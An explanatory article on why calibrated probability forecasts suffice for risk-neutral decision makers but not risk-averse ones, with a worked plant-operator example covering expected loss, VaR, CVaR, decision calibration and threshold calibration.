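# Why calibrated forecasts suffice for risk-neutral decision makers but not for risk-averse ones

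## What do calibrated, risk-neutral and risk-averse mean?

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an uncertain event, such as rain tomorrow or a machine failure. A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities they give match how often the events happen. For example, if a calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on each of a thousand days, it rains on about 200 of them. Meteorologists and statisticians have long judged forecasters by their calibration, and computer scientists now apply the same test to machine-learning models.

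Calibration matters in practice because people base decisions on forecasts. Someone with little else to go on must decide whether to treat a forecast as the true probability, and the answer may depend on their attitude to risk. A risk-neutral person cares only about expected loss, which is the average loss over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A risk-averse person gives bad outcomes more weight than that average does.

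### Calibrated forecasts

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) describes how to check calibration from a forecaster's record. For all the days on which the stated chance of rain was close to 30%, one calculates the proportion on which it rained, then does the same for every other forecast value and plots the proportions against the forecasts. For a well-calibrated forecaster, the points lie on the diagonal. If it rained on only 20% of the "30%" days, a user might do best to read a 30% forecast as 20%.

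In symbols, let X be the information available to the forecaster on a given day, p(X) the probability that the forecaster announces, and Y the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, call the forecast perfectly calibrated if

P(Y = 1 given p(X) = v) = v, for every value v that the forecaster announces.

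Calibration is a condition on groups of days, not on any single day. Dawid saw this as an advantage, because nobody has to say what the "true" probability of rain on a particular day is. It also means that two calibrated forecasters can disagree, with one giving a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and the other 30%. Gopalan and Hu see no contradiction in this, because each number is an average over a different set of days.

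Calibration also does not make a forecast informative. A forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone make decisions that depend on tomorrow's weather in particular.

Many decisions turn on more than a yes or a no. The forecaster may then announce a whole distribution q, with a probability q(y) for each possible outcome y. Full calibration requires that

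P(Y = y given that the forecast is q) = q(y), for every outcome y and every distribution q that the forecaster announces.

*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) calls this distribution calibration, and *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2022) calls it auto-calibration. For a yes/no event, it is equivalent to the earlier definition, because one probability determines the whole distribution. With three or more outcomes, a forecast can pass weaker calibration tests and still fail this one.

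Gneiting and Resin give an example with three outcomes, which one can think of as a low, a middle and a high loss. The forecaster uses three distributions equally often:

| Forecast (low, middle, high) | What happens (low, middle, high) |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

Across all cases, each outcome has an average forecast probability of one third and happens one third of the time. The forecasts also pass the most popular check for numerical outcomes, which is roughly whether outcomes fall below the forecast's 10% point a tenth of the time, below its 20% point a fifth of the time, and so on. But when the forecast is the one in the top row, a user who trusts it prepares for a 25% chance of the high loss, which then happens 40% of the time.

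### The plant operator

Suppose an operator decides each morning whether to run a plant. Running it costs nothing if the plant works and 100 if it fails. Keeping it shut for the day costs 5, whether or not it would have failed. A calibrated forecaster puts the chance that the plant will fail if it runs at 2% on 80% of days and 20% on the rest.

These costs make up a loss function, a rule that gives a number L(a, y) to each action a and outcome y. Economists more often work with utilities, which people want to be large; a loss is a utility with its sign reversed. If the forecast is the distribution q, the expected loss of an action is

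E[L(a, Y)] = the sum over outcomes y of q(y) × L(a, y).

On a 2% day, proceeding has an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 0 = 2 and halting has an expected loss of 5, so a risk-neutral operator proceeds. On a 20% day, proceeding has an expected loss of 20, so the same operator halts.

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss problem and have used it since the 1960s to study the value of forecasts. If a precaution costs C and an unprotected event causes a loss of L, the expected loss without the precaution is pL, where p is the forecast probability. The rule in Palmer and Richardson (2014), *Decisions, decisions…!*, is therefore to take the precaution when p exceeds C/L. For the plant, that threshold is 5/100, or 5%. Gopalan and Hu's umbrella example differs slightly because carrying an umbrella causes a loss of 0.1 on a dry day but none on a wet day, while getting wet causes a loss of 0.9.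 The expected loss is 0.1 × (1 − p) with the umbrella and 0.9 × p without it, and the two are equal at p = 10%.

A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. If the plant ran every day, it would fail on 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6% of days, so a forecaster who announced 5.6% every morning would also be calibrated. A risk-neutral operator with that forecast would halt every day and lose 5 each time. With the original forecasts, the same operator loses 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6 a day on average.

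### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

An operator who worries about bad days may want to look only at the worst of them. The two usual ways of doing so come from finance. Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest loss that is exceeded with probability at most α:

VaR = the smallest t such that P(L > t) ≤ α, where L now stands for the random loss from a fixed action.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α, also called expected shortfall, is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) contrasts it with value at risk (VaR) using the worst 5% of cases, where VaR is the smallest loss and CVaR is the average loss.

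On the 2% day, with α at 5%, proceeding has a 2% chance of losing more than 0. This is within the permitted 5%, so the VaR of proceeding is 0. Halting always loses 5, so its VaR is 5, and an operator who minimises VaR therefore proceeds.

The CVaR of proceeding needs more care. For losses that vary continuously, *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) gives the textbook formula, the expected loss given that the loss is at least the VaR. Here that formula breaks down. The VaR is 0 and every loss is at least 0, so it returns the ordinary expected loss of 2. Acerbi and Tasche's definition covers losses that come in lumps. Written in losses, it is

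CVaR = (1/α) × ( E[L; L ≥ VaR] − VaR × (P(L ≥ VaR) − α) ),

where E[L; L ≥ VaR] counts the loss when it is at least the VaR and counts zero otherwise. The second term removes whatever part of the group "loss at least VaR" goes beyond the worst fraction α. On the 2% day the formula gives (1/0.05) × (2 − 0) = 40. A direct count agrees: the worst 5% of such days consists of 2% on which the plant fails and 3% on which nothing happens, and (2 × 100 + 3 × 0)/5 = 40. Halting has a CVaR of 5. An operator who minimises CVaR therefore halts.

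| The operator minimises | Proceed, 2% day | Proceed, 20% day | Halt, either day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 2 | 20 | 5 |
| VaR at 5% | 0 | 100 | 5 |
| CVaR at 5% | 40 | 100 | 5 |

All three operators halt when the forecast is 20%. When it is 2%, their decisions differ, even though they all trust the same forecast.

The VaR operator agrees with the risk-neutral one here only because C/L and α both happen to be 5%. The risk-neutral operator halts when the chance of failure exceeds C/L, while the VaR operator halts when it exceeds α, which doesn't depend on the cost of failure. If that cost rose to 100,000, the expected loss of proceeding on a 2% day would be 2,000, and the risk-neutral operator would halt. The VaR of proceeding would still be 0. In Simeone's terms, VaR constrains how often failure happens and carries no information about how severe it is. CVaR does depend on severity,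 and would rise to 40,000. Even at the original cost, it leads the operator to halt whenever the chance of failure exceeds 0.25%.

Acerbi and Tasche mainly object to VaR because the VaR of a combined risk can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. For example, three independent plants, each with a 2% chance of failure, each have a VaR of 0. But the chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%, so the VaR of their total loss is 100. The CVaR of the total is about 102, which is less than 120, the sum of the three plants' CVaRs of 40 each.

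There is another way to write CVaR, which makes it easier to minimise. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proved for continuous losses that

CVaR = the minimum over t of ( t + (1/α) × E[max(L − t, 0)] ),

and that the smallest t achieving the minimum is the VaR. One can think of t as a reserve set aside in advance, with any loss beyond it penalised at the rate 1/α. On the 2% day each unit of reserve costs 1 and saves only 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 in expected penalty. The best reserve is therefore 0, and the total is again 40. (Rockafellar and Uryasev label levels by the share of cases outside the tail, so their 95% is 5% here.)

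### Three kinds of risk aversion

"Risk-averse" covers at least three different aims, and results about one of them need not carry over to the others.

Economists usually model risk aversion with a concave utility, in which each further unit of loss hurts more than the one before. A risk-averse person then minimises E[φ(L)], where the penalty φ grows faster than the loss L. Suppose φ squares the loss. On a day with a 2% chance of losing 100, proceeding has an expected penalty of 0.02 × 100² = 200, while halting, which loses 5 for certain, has a penalty of 5² = 25, so the operator halts. The operator is still minimising an average, but in units of penalty rather than loss, so whether someone counts as risk-neutral depends on the units in which losses are stated.

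The VaR and CVaR operators above applied a tail objective to each forecast. Each morning, the operator works out the distribution of losses that the day's forecast implies for each action, then picks the action with the smallest VaR or CVaR, without considering other days.

A tail objective can also apply to all cases together. The operator then chooses a policy, a rule for what to do after each forecast, and looks at the worst 5% of all days under that policy. Suppose the policy is to proceed when the forecast is 2% and halt when it is 20%. The operator loses 100 on 1.6% of all days, 5 on 20% of them and nothing on the rest, which gives a VaR of 5 and a CVaR of 35.4. Averaging the daily CVaRs (40 on days with a 2% forecast and 5 on days with a 20% forecast) gives 33. *Conditionally Risk-Averse Contextual Bandits* (2022) makes the general point that risk over all cases is not an average of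 the risks in each, because it depends on the complete distribution of losses.

The choice of policy can also change. Suppose an operator reverses the sensible policy, halting on 2% days and proceeding on 20% days. The plant then fails on 0.2 × 20% = 4% of all days, which is within the permitted 5%, so the VaR over all days is 5, the same as under the sensible policy. But the average loss is 8 a day instead of 2.6. An operator who applied VaR to each forecast would never choose this policy, because the VaR of proceeding on a 20% day is 100. *Risk-averse Decision Making with Contextual Information* (2025) shows that CVaR also has this gap, since a policy with the smallest CVaR over all cases may not have the smallest CVaR in every kind of case.

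The choice between the two tail objectives depends on whether good results elsewhere can offset a bad result in one case. They often can for an investor with many holdings, but not for a firm that has promised each customer a certain quality of service. *Conditionally Risk-Averse Contextual Bandits* gives the firm as an example of when to judge risk case by case.

When losses add up over time, the tail that matters is the tail of the total loss. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) models a month of daily warnings about a hazard that occurs on one day in thirty, with a precaution that costs a tenth of the damage. The expected total loss was smallest when the warning system raised false alarms on 8% of the days without the hazard, while the VaR of the total was smallest at 23%. In this model, someone who wants to avoid an extreme monthly loss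 should accept far more false alarms than someone who wants a low average loss.

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) ask what form of prediction is most useful to the person who acts on it. For risk-neutral people, they call calibration "the right language for communicating uncertainty", because the best such a person can do with a calibrated forecast is act as if it were true. For risk-averse people, whom they define as wanting a limit on their loss that holds with probability at least 1 − α, they propose prediction sets, which are sets of outcomes built to contain the true one with that probability. A risk-averse operator might instead want to minimise a growing penalty, the CVaR of each day's loss, or the CVaR over all days. For each of these aims, we can ask whether a calibrated forecast is the right form of prediction and,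 if not, what is.

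## Why should someone who minimises expected loss act as if a calibrated forecast were true?

A risk-neutral operator who receives a forecast could trust it, raise it to be safe, or ignore it. If the forecast is fully calibrated and the operator has no other information, no alternative has a lower expected loss than trusting it. The proof relies on a property of averages that other measures of risk lack.

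### The theorem and its proof

A policy π assigns an action π(q) to each forecast q. We write ℓ(a, q) for the expected loss of action a if outcomes follow q. The best response to q, written a\*(q), is the action that minimises ℓ(a, q).

With a fully calibrated forecast, always choosing the best response gives an expected loss no larger than that of any other policy that uses only the forecast. Simeone proves this theorem for utilities. For losses, take any policy π and let P(q) be the share of cases in which the forecast is q.

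1. Group the cases by forecast. The expected loss of π is the sum over q of P(q) × (the average loss from π(q) when the forecast is q).
2. Replace true frequencies by forecast ones. Full calibration means that when the forecast is q, each outcome y happens with frequency q(y). The average loss in that group is therefore ℓ(π(q), q).
3. Minimise in each group. By definition, ℓ(a\*(q), q) ≤ ℓ(π(q), q).
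4. Average over the groups. The sum of P(q) × ℓ(a\*(q), q) is at most the sum of P(q) × ℓ(π(q), q). The smaller sum is the expected loss of always choosing the best response, and the larger one is the expected loss of π.

Steps 1 and 4 hold only if the decision maker minimises expected loss. The average loss over all cases is the average of the group losses, weighted by group size, so making the best choice in every group also gives the lowest average loss overall. VaR and CVaR over all cases are not weighted averages of the group values. For example, the plant's overall CVaR was 35.4, while its average daily CVaR was 33.

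Step 2 requires full calibration, so it fails for the three-outcome forecaster in the previous section, who announced a 25% chance of a high loss that happened 40% of the time. It also requires the loss to depend only on the action and the outcome. If a failure caused a larger loss in winter, the operator would need a forecast that was calibrated in winter, which calibration over the whole year does not guarantee.

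The plant operator has two possible forecasts and two actions, which makes four policies:

| Policy | Loss on 2% days (80% of days) | Loss on 20% days (20% of days) | Average daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecast | 2 (proceed) | 5 (halt) | 2.6 |
| Always halt | 5 (halt) | 5 (halt) | 5 |
| Always proceed | 2 (proceed) | 20 (proceed) | 5.6 |
| Do the reverse | 5 (halt) | 20 (proceed) | 8 |

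The operator does not have to compare all four. Choosing the smaller loss for each forecast leads straight to the best policy.

The proof does not depend on these particular losses. An operator who loses 30 by halting, instead of 5, should proceed every day on the same forecasts. A forecaster can therefore serve people without knowing their losses. The converse also holds. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains, for yes/no events, that a forecast everyone can safely trust, whatever their losses, must be calibrated. If the plant failed on 8% of the "2%" days, anyone whose threshold for halting lies between 2% and 8% would proceed on those days, even though halting would have a lower expected loss.

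### From game theory to machine learning

The link between calibration and good decisions first appeared in game theory. In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, Foster and Vohra (1997) studied a repeated game in which each of two players makes calibrated forecasts of the other's moves and plays a best response to them. Foster and Vohra proved that the frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria, in which neither player could gain by replacing one of their actions with another every time they would have played it.

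Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) brought the idea to machine learning in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*. They considered a company that sells one prediction model to many hospitals, each with its own treatments and costs. They showed that full calibration gives every hospital two guarantees. The first, which they call "no regret", is the theorem above. The second, "accurate loss estimation", is that the loss a hospital calculates from the predictions equals, on average, the loss it then incurs.

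The guarantee about loss estimates comes from step 2 of the proof, which holds for any policy, not just the best one. Before the year begins, the plant operator can calculate that following the forecast will lose 2.6 a day on average and that always proceeding, even if never tried, would lose 5.6. The operator can also value changes to the plant. If a backup machine reduced the loss from halting from 5 to 3, the average loss would fall to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2, so the machine is worth up to 0.4 a day.

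Knowing the loss in advance matters most when outcomes arrive late or never. Zhao and colleagues point out that a hospital may be unable to follow up all its patients, and so cannot wait to see how its decisions turn out. They tested this with a model that assigned probabilities to seven skin conditions from images, and a hospital that had to decide whether to treat. The hospital's true loss was generally much greater than the loss calculated from the predictions, but the two almost matched after the model was recalibrated. In a broader test with 500 randomly drawn loss functions, recalibration narrowed the gap between calculated and true losses but reduced the true losses only slightly, so most of the benefit was in estimating losses more accurately.

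### A calibrated forecast need not be informative

The theorem compares different ways of using the same forecast and doesn't show whether that forecast is useful. With the constant 5.6% forecast from the previous section, the lowest loss the operator can achieve is 5 a day, which the operator could also achieve without a forecast.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures the value of a forecast by how much it reduces expected loss compared with the best fixed action. At the plant, the best fixed action is to halt, which gives a loss of 5 a day. The forecasts of 2% and 20% reduce the expected loss to 2.6, so they are worth 5 − 2.6 = 2.4 a day. The constant forecast is worth nothing.

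A miscalibrated forecast can be more useful than a calibrated one. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, consider an event that happens every second day. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated, and so is a perfect forecast that alternates between 0% and 100%. A forecast that alternates between 10% and 90% is not calibrated, but it is much more informative than the constant one. Suppose the event is a plant failure that costs 100, and halting costs 20. An operator who trusts the constant forecast halts every day and loses 20 a day. One who trusts the 10%/90% forecast halts only on days when the plant would fail, and loses 10 a day on average.

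Forecasters often separate the two qualities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. It is the sum of a calibration score, which measures how far forecasts are from the observed frequencies, and a refinement score, which measures how much uncertainty would remain after correcting the forecasts to match those frequencies. Lower is better for both. For the event that happens every second day, Foster and Hart (2023) give the constant forecast a calibration score of 0 and a refinement score of 0.25, while the perfect forecast scores 0 on both. The 10%/90% forecast scores 0.01 for calibration and 0 for refinement.

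The split into calibration and refinement also works in units of loss. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that every decision problem has its own version of the Brier score, built from the losses of someone who trusts the forecast. The calibration part is the extra loss from responding to the forecast instead of to the observed frequencies. The refinement part is the loss that would remain after correcting the forecasts, minus the loss with perfect foresight. At the plant, someone with perfect foresight would halt only on the 5.6% of days when it was going to fail, and lose 0.28 a day. Both calibrated forecasters have a calibration part of 0. The refinement part is 2.6 − 0.28 = 2.32 for the forecaster who distinguishes 2% days from 20% days, and 5 − 0.28 = 4.72 for the one who does not.

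A good calibration record does not prove expertise. Foster and Vohra (2011) give a proof that forecasters who choose their forecasts partly at random can be calibrated against any sequence of outcomes, even if they know nothing about the weather.

The theorem also covers only policies that use the forecast alone. Hullman and colleagues warn that someone with private information may do worse by trusting a calibrated forecast than by relying on what they know. Suppose that on 50 of every 1,000 "2%" days the operator hears a grinding noise, and that 15 of the 20 failures fall on those days. The forecast is still calibrated, but the chance of failure is 30% on days with the noise and about 0.5% on the others. Over the 1,000 days, an operator who ignores the noise loses 20 × 100 = 2,000, while one who halts on hearing it loses 50 × 5 + 5 × 100 = 750.

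Even without such a clue, the operator is relying on an average over days whose risks may differ. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that the supplier of a calibrated model can promise a hospital something about its patients as a group, but the hospital cannot promise any one patient a low expected loss on the basis of calibration alone.

### When calibration is only approximate

Real forecasters are never perfectly calibrated, so users need to know how much they can lose by trusting a slightly miscalibrated forecast. For a yes/no event, let r be the frequency of the event when the forecast is p. The expected calibration error is the average of |p − r| over all cases. Let R be the largest possible loss minus the smallest.

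Consider the cases with forecast p. Someone who trusts the forecast chooses a, the best response to p, when they should choose b, the best response to r. Writing ℓ(a, p) for the expected loss of a when the event has probability p, the extra loss is

ℓ(a, r) − ℓ(b, r) = [ℓ(a, r) − ℓ(a, p)] + [ℓ(a, p) − ℓ(b, p)] + [ℓ(b, p) − ℓ(b, r)].

The middle bracket is at most 0, because a is the best response to p. Each of the other brackets compares the expected loss of a single action under two probabilities. Changing the probability from p to r changes that expected loss by |p − r| times the difference between the action's two possible losses, which is at most R. The extra loss is therefore at most 2 × R × |p − r|. Averaging over all forecasts gives

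extra expected loss from trusting the forecast ≤ 2 × R × expected calibration error.

*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) states this bound for payoffs between 0 and 1 and traces it to 2023 work by Kleinberg and colleagues. The same derivation works for more than two outcomes if one replaces |p − r| with half the sum of the absolute differences between the forecast and true probabilities.

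The bound holds for every decision problem with the same range of losses, so it is often far too loose for any particular one. In Hu and Wu's example, a forecaster announces a 40% chance of rain when the true frequency is 20%, and 60% when it is 80%. The calibration error is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is above 50% loses nothing by trusting the forecasts, because each is on the correct side of the threshold.

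Suppose the plant fails on 4% of the "2%" days and 30% of the "20%" days. The calibration error is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036, so the bound allows an extra loss of up to 2 × 100 × 0.036 = 7.2 a day. The actual extra loss is 0, because the operator should still proceed on the "2%" days and halt on the "20%" days. However, the average loss is 4.2 a day, so the operator's budget, based on an expected loss of 2.6, is too low.

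Suppose instead that the plant fails on 8% of the "2%" days and that the 20% forecasts are correct. The calibration error is 0.048 and the bound is 9.6. The operator proceeds on the "2%" days at an expected loss of 8, when halting would result in a loss of 5. This adds 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to the average daily loss.

The operator's problem arises because a small change in the forecast reverses the decision at a threshold. When the losses from trusting a forecast change gradually with the forecast, Foster and Hart's 2026 paper gives a bound that grows with the square of the error, so small errors add much less loss. The possible extra loss also grows with the range R. If a failure caused a loss of 100,000, the same calibration error would allow an extra loss a thousand times as large.

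To use the bound, the operator has to estimate the calibration error from past forecasts, which is difficult if the forecasts rarely repeat. Bairaktari and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts all lie between one third and two thirds and never repeat. Each forecast has only one outcome to check it against, so every observed frequency is 0 or 1, and every forecast looks wrong by at least a third. More data does not help, because the new forecasts do not repeat either.

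One remedy is to round the forecasts and respond to the rounded values. The bound then applies to the calibration error of the rounded forecasts, which the operator can estimate because each value comes up many times. Using fewer values makes the estimate more reliable but the rounding coarser. The best number of values is roughly the cube root of the number of cases, or about ten for 1,000 days. But at the plant, rounding down to the nearest 10% would turn a 7% chance of failure into 0%, and the operator would proceed on a day when halting has the lower expected loss.

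## How much calibration does that argument need?

The proof that a risk-neutral person should trust the forecast assumed full calibration. This is realistic for a yes/no event, where about ten rounded values cover every possible forecast, but not when there are many possible outcomes. The forecast matters to the plant operator only through which of two actions it leads to, so a much weaker condition is enough.

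### Why full calibration needs so much data

Full calibration is a condition on every distribution the forecaster announces, and the number of possible distributions can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Suppose a forecaster always rules out half of the outcomes and gives the rest equal probabilities. There are 252 possible forecasts with 10 outcomes, 184,756 with 20, and about 138 billion with 40.

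No test can avoid the problem, as Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) prove in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*. They compare two worlds with the same long list of possible forecasts. In the first, each outcome is a fresh random draw from the forecast, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. In the second, one random draw per forecast fixes the outcome that follows it every time, so the forecaster is badly miscalibrated. Nobody can tell the two worlds apart until a forecast repeats. As in the birthday paradox, the number of cases this takes is roughly the square root of the number of possible forecasts. For the forecaster who rules out half of the outcomes, that is about 370,000 cases with 40 outcomes and more than 300 billion with 80.

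Engineers therefore often use weaker checks. They may test whether the probability of each outcome is calibrated on its own, but this does not cover combinations of outcomes. In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, a model's probabilities for "cat" and for "dog" are each calibrated, but their sum poorly predicts whether a picture shows one or the other. Another common check covers only the most likely outcome. Zhao and colleagues show that this is exactly what people need if they either name an outcome or answer "I don't know" for a fixed penalty, though other choices may require a different check.

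### Decision calibration

Decision calibration requires forecasts to be right on average over the cases in which they lead to each action. For every action a and every outcome y,

the average of q(y) over cases where a\*(q) = a must equal the frequency of y in those cases.

Zhao and colleagues introduced the idea as a requirement of accurate loss estimation. The formula above is a slightly stronger version used in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025).

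Suppose that over 1,500 days the forecaster puts the plant's chance of failure at 1% on 800 days, 4% on 400 and 20% on 300. The operator, whose threshold for halting is 5%, proceeds on the first 1,200 of these. The forecasts imply 8 + 16 = 24 failures on those days, and 60 failures on the other 300 if the plant had run. Decision calibration requires only that these two totals are right. It does not matter how the 24 failures divide between the "1%" days and the "4%" days. (To check the total for the other 300 days, the operator needs some way to find out whether the idle plant would have failed, such as an inspection.)

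If the operator replaces each forecast with the average for its action, the forecasts become 2% on 1,200 days and 20% on 300. The new forecasts are fully calibrated and lead to the same actions as before, with the same average loss of 2.6 a day. Zhao and colleagues prove that this replacement works for any loss function with finitely many actions.

The two checks depend on this operator's losses. Another operator, who loses only 2 by halting, has a threshold of 2% and so proceeds only on the "1%" days. If all 24 failures fall on those days, the plant fails on 3% of them, and the second operator loses an average of 3 a day by proceeding instead of the 2 a day that halting would lose.

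A supplier who knows every user's losses can run each user's checks. A supplier who doesn't know them can aim for decision calibration for every user with at most a given number of actions. The method of Zhao and colleagues searches for the way of dividing the forecasts between actions that gives the largest average errors, shifts the forecasts to remove those errors, and repeats. The amount of data it needs grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and outcomes. But Gopalan and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, no algorithm can do the search in polynomial time, even for users with two actions.

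In practice, Zhao and colleagues used an approximate search. They tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using 40,000 images for recalibration and 10,000 for testing. The search narrowed the gap between calculated and actual losses even with 1,000 categories, though the benefit was smaller than with fewer categories.

### The worst case under a partial guarantee

A decision-calibrated forecaster may still be wrong about particular forecasts, so the operator might wonder whether to be more cautious. One option is to halt on the "4%" days as well. The table compares the average daily losses of the two policies for three ways in which the 24 failures could be spread:

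| Where the 24 failures fall | Follow the forecast | Also halt on "4%" days |
|---|---|---|
| 8 on "1%" days, 16 on "4%" days | 2.60 | 2.87 |
| All on "4%" days | 2.60 | 2.33 |
| All on "1%" days | 2.60 | 3.93 |

The operator knows only that the totals are right. Halting on the "4%" days would help if all the failures fell on them, but it could just as well cost more than it saves.

Kiyani and colleagues turn this comparison into a general rule. Let r(q) be the true distribution of outcomes when the forecast is q. A calibration guarantee rules out some possibilities for r and leaves a set R of "realities" consistent with it. A cautious decision maker then chooses the policy π that minimises

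the largest value, over all r in R, of the average of ℓ(π(q), r(q)).

Under full calibration, R contains only the reality in which every forecast is exactly right, so the best response is optimal. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best response is also optimal under decision calibration, even though R may then contain many realities. Written in losses, the argument has three steps:

1. Following the forecast gives the same average loss in every consistent reality. Take all the cases that lead to action a. Because expected loss is linear in the probabilities, the average loss in this group depends only on the average true distribution. Decision calibration makes that equal to the average forecast.
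2. One of the consistent realities is the one in which every forecast is exactly right. In that reality, no policy has a lower loss than the best response.
3. The worst-case loss of any other policy is at least its loss in that reality, and therefore at least the loss from following the forecast.

This conclusion is weaker than the theorem for full calibration. If all the failures fall on "4%" days, a better policy exists, but the operator cannot tell that from the guarantee.

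Adding calibration guarantees does not change the optimal policy, but weakening them can. If the operator knows only that the forecasts are right on average over all 1,500 days, the 84 failures could have happened on any of those days. The policy that does best in the worst case then ignores the forecasts and responds to the overall frequency of 5.6%, which means halting every day and losing 5. More generally, if forecasts are right on average within each of several ranges, the policy that does best in the worst case responds to the average forecast in each range.

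The result also holds approximately when the checks are slightly off. Kiyani and colleagues show that with m actions and an error of at most ε in each check, following the forecast has a worst-case loss within m × S × ε of the lowest possible, where S measures how fast an action's expected loss can change with the probabilities. The plant has two actions, and its S is 100. If the largest error is 15 failures in 1,500 days, ε is 0.01, so the worst-case loss is within 2 × 100 × 0.01 = 2 a day of the lowest possible.

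### Tests on bike hire and house prices

Many forecasters are not decision-calibrated, but ordinary training can still give a partial guarantee. If a neural network with a linear final layer is fully trained to minimise squared error, its errors average to zero when weighted by its forecasts. Kiyani and colleagues used this guarantee to calculate worst-case policies for two decisions. In one, a bike-hire firm used forecasts of daily demand to set its capacity at 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 times the normal level. In the other, an investor used forecasts of Californian house prices to choose among three levels of investment.

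They trained each network on 60% of the data, used 20% to calculate the worst-case policy and tested on the rest. The tests covered ordinary conditions and two altered versions of the outcomes. Each alteration was as harmful as possible to one of the two policies while still respecting the guarantee. The results are utilities, so higher is better:

| Test | Trust the forecast | Worst-case policy |
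|---|---|---|
| Bikes, ordinary conditions | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Bikes, worst case for trusting the forecast | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| Bikes, worst case for the worst-case policy | 0.402 | 0.410 |
| Housing, ordinary conditions | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Housing, worst case for trusting the forecast | 0.155 | 0.166 |
| Housing, worst case for the worst-case policy | 0.160 | 0.164 |

For bikes, caution raised the average loss by 0.011 in ordinary conditions and lowered the loss by 0.019 in the case most harmful to someone who trusts the forecast. These worst cases were constructed mathematically, so the experiment does not show how often such harmful changes occur in real conditions.

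The guarantee can also fail when the mix of forecasts changes. Suppose all 24 failures fall on "4%" days, so the true failure rates are 0% and 6%. If the two forecasts then become equally common, with 600 days each, the forecasts imply 6 + 24 = 30 failures, but 36 happen. The forecaster is no longer decision-calibrated, even though the failure rate after each forecast is unchanged. A fully calibrated forecaster would have been decision-calibrated both before and after the change.

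*Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (Preciado, 2026) develops extra checks for controllers that face such changes. In one simulation with 240 types of situation, guarding against a specified family of changes took three extra checks, and two of them removed at least 80.8% of the worst-case error in the calculated value of the controller's plans. But in another simulation, corrections tailored to the controller's plans cut its expected cost by 2.6%, less than the 3.2% cut from general-purpose corrections of the same complexity.

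### Decisions that depend on a threshold

When outcomes are numbers, the usual test is average calibration, which requires the outcome to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile 10% of the time, below its 20th percentile 20% of the time, and so on. *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* (Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) shows that a forecaster can pass this test and still mislead people about the losses from their decisions.

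Their main example is a hospital that books a new patient if a current one is likely to leave soon. Suppose the current patients fall into two groups of equal size. A forecaster predicts that patients in group A are equally likely to stay for any time between 0 and 4 days, and those in group B for any time between 4 and 8. In fact, half of group A stay for more than 3 days, while nobody in group B stays for more than 7. If the stays are otherwise evenly spread, the errors cancel and the forecaster passes the test of average calibration.

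Now suppose the hospital loses 10 if it books a new patient and the bed is not free after 3 days, and 4 if it turns the new patient away. For a bed in group A, the forecast implies a 25% chance that the bed is still in use, so the expected loss from booking is 2.5. That is less than 4, so the hospital books the patient. But the true chance is 50%, which makes the expected loss 5. The errors in group B don't offset this loss, because the hospital never offers those beds.

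Threshold calibration requires the forecaster to pass the same test separately on each side of every such decision. If F is the forecast's cumulative distribution, so that F(y) is the forecast probability of an outcome of at most y, the condition is

P(F(Y) ≤ c given F(y₀) ≤ α) = c, for every cutoff y₀ and all α and c between 0 and 1.

The corresponding condition for F(y₀) > α then follows. Sahoo and colleagues consider people who choose between two actions and whose loss depends on which side of a cutoff the outcome falls. They prove that threshold calibration is exactly what these people need to calculate their average loss correctly, whatever the cutoff and the sizes of the losses.

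Researchers tested the idea on several datasets, including hospital stays and protein measurements, using simulated decision makers with different cutoffs and costs. Threshold calibration narrowed the gap between calculated and actual losses the most. Average calibration did not reliably narrow it for the protein data. When the forecasts came from a more flexible family of distributions, attempts at full calibration widened the gap and increased actual losses, probably because too few cases had similar forecasts. Threshold calibration left actual losses about the same or slightly lower, so its main benefit was again better estimates of those losses.

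### One forecaster for many users over time

The guarantees so far assume that future cases resemble past ones. Researchers also study forecasters who must handle any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent chooses after seeing the earlier forecasts. They judge these forecasters by the user's regret, which is the extra loss the user incurs over T days compared with the best single action in hindsight.

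Swap regret is a stricter measure. It compares the user's loss with the lowest loss they could have had by replacing each action with another every time they took it. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a commuter who looks back at all the days they took route A. If their swap regret is low, taking route B on all of those days would not have saved them much time.

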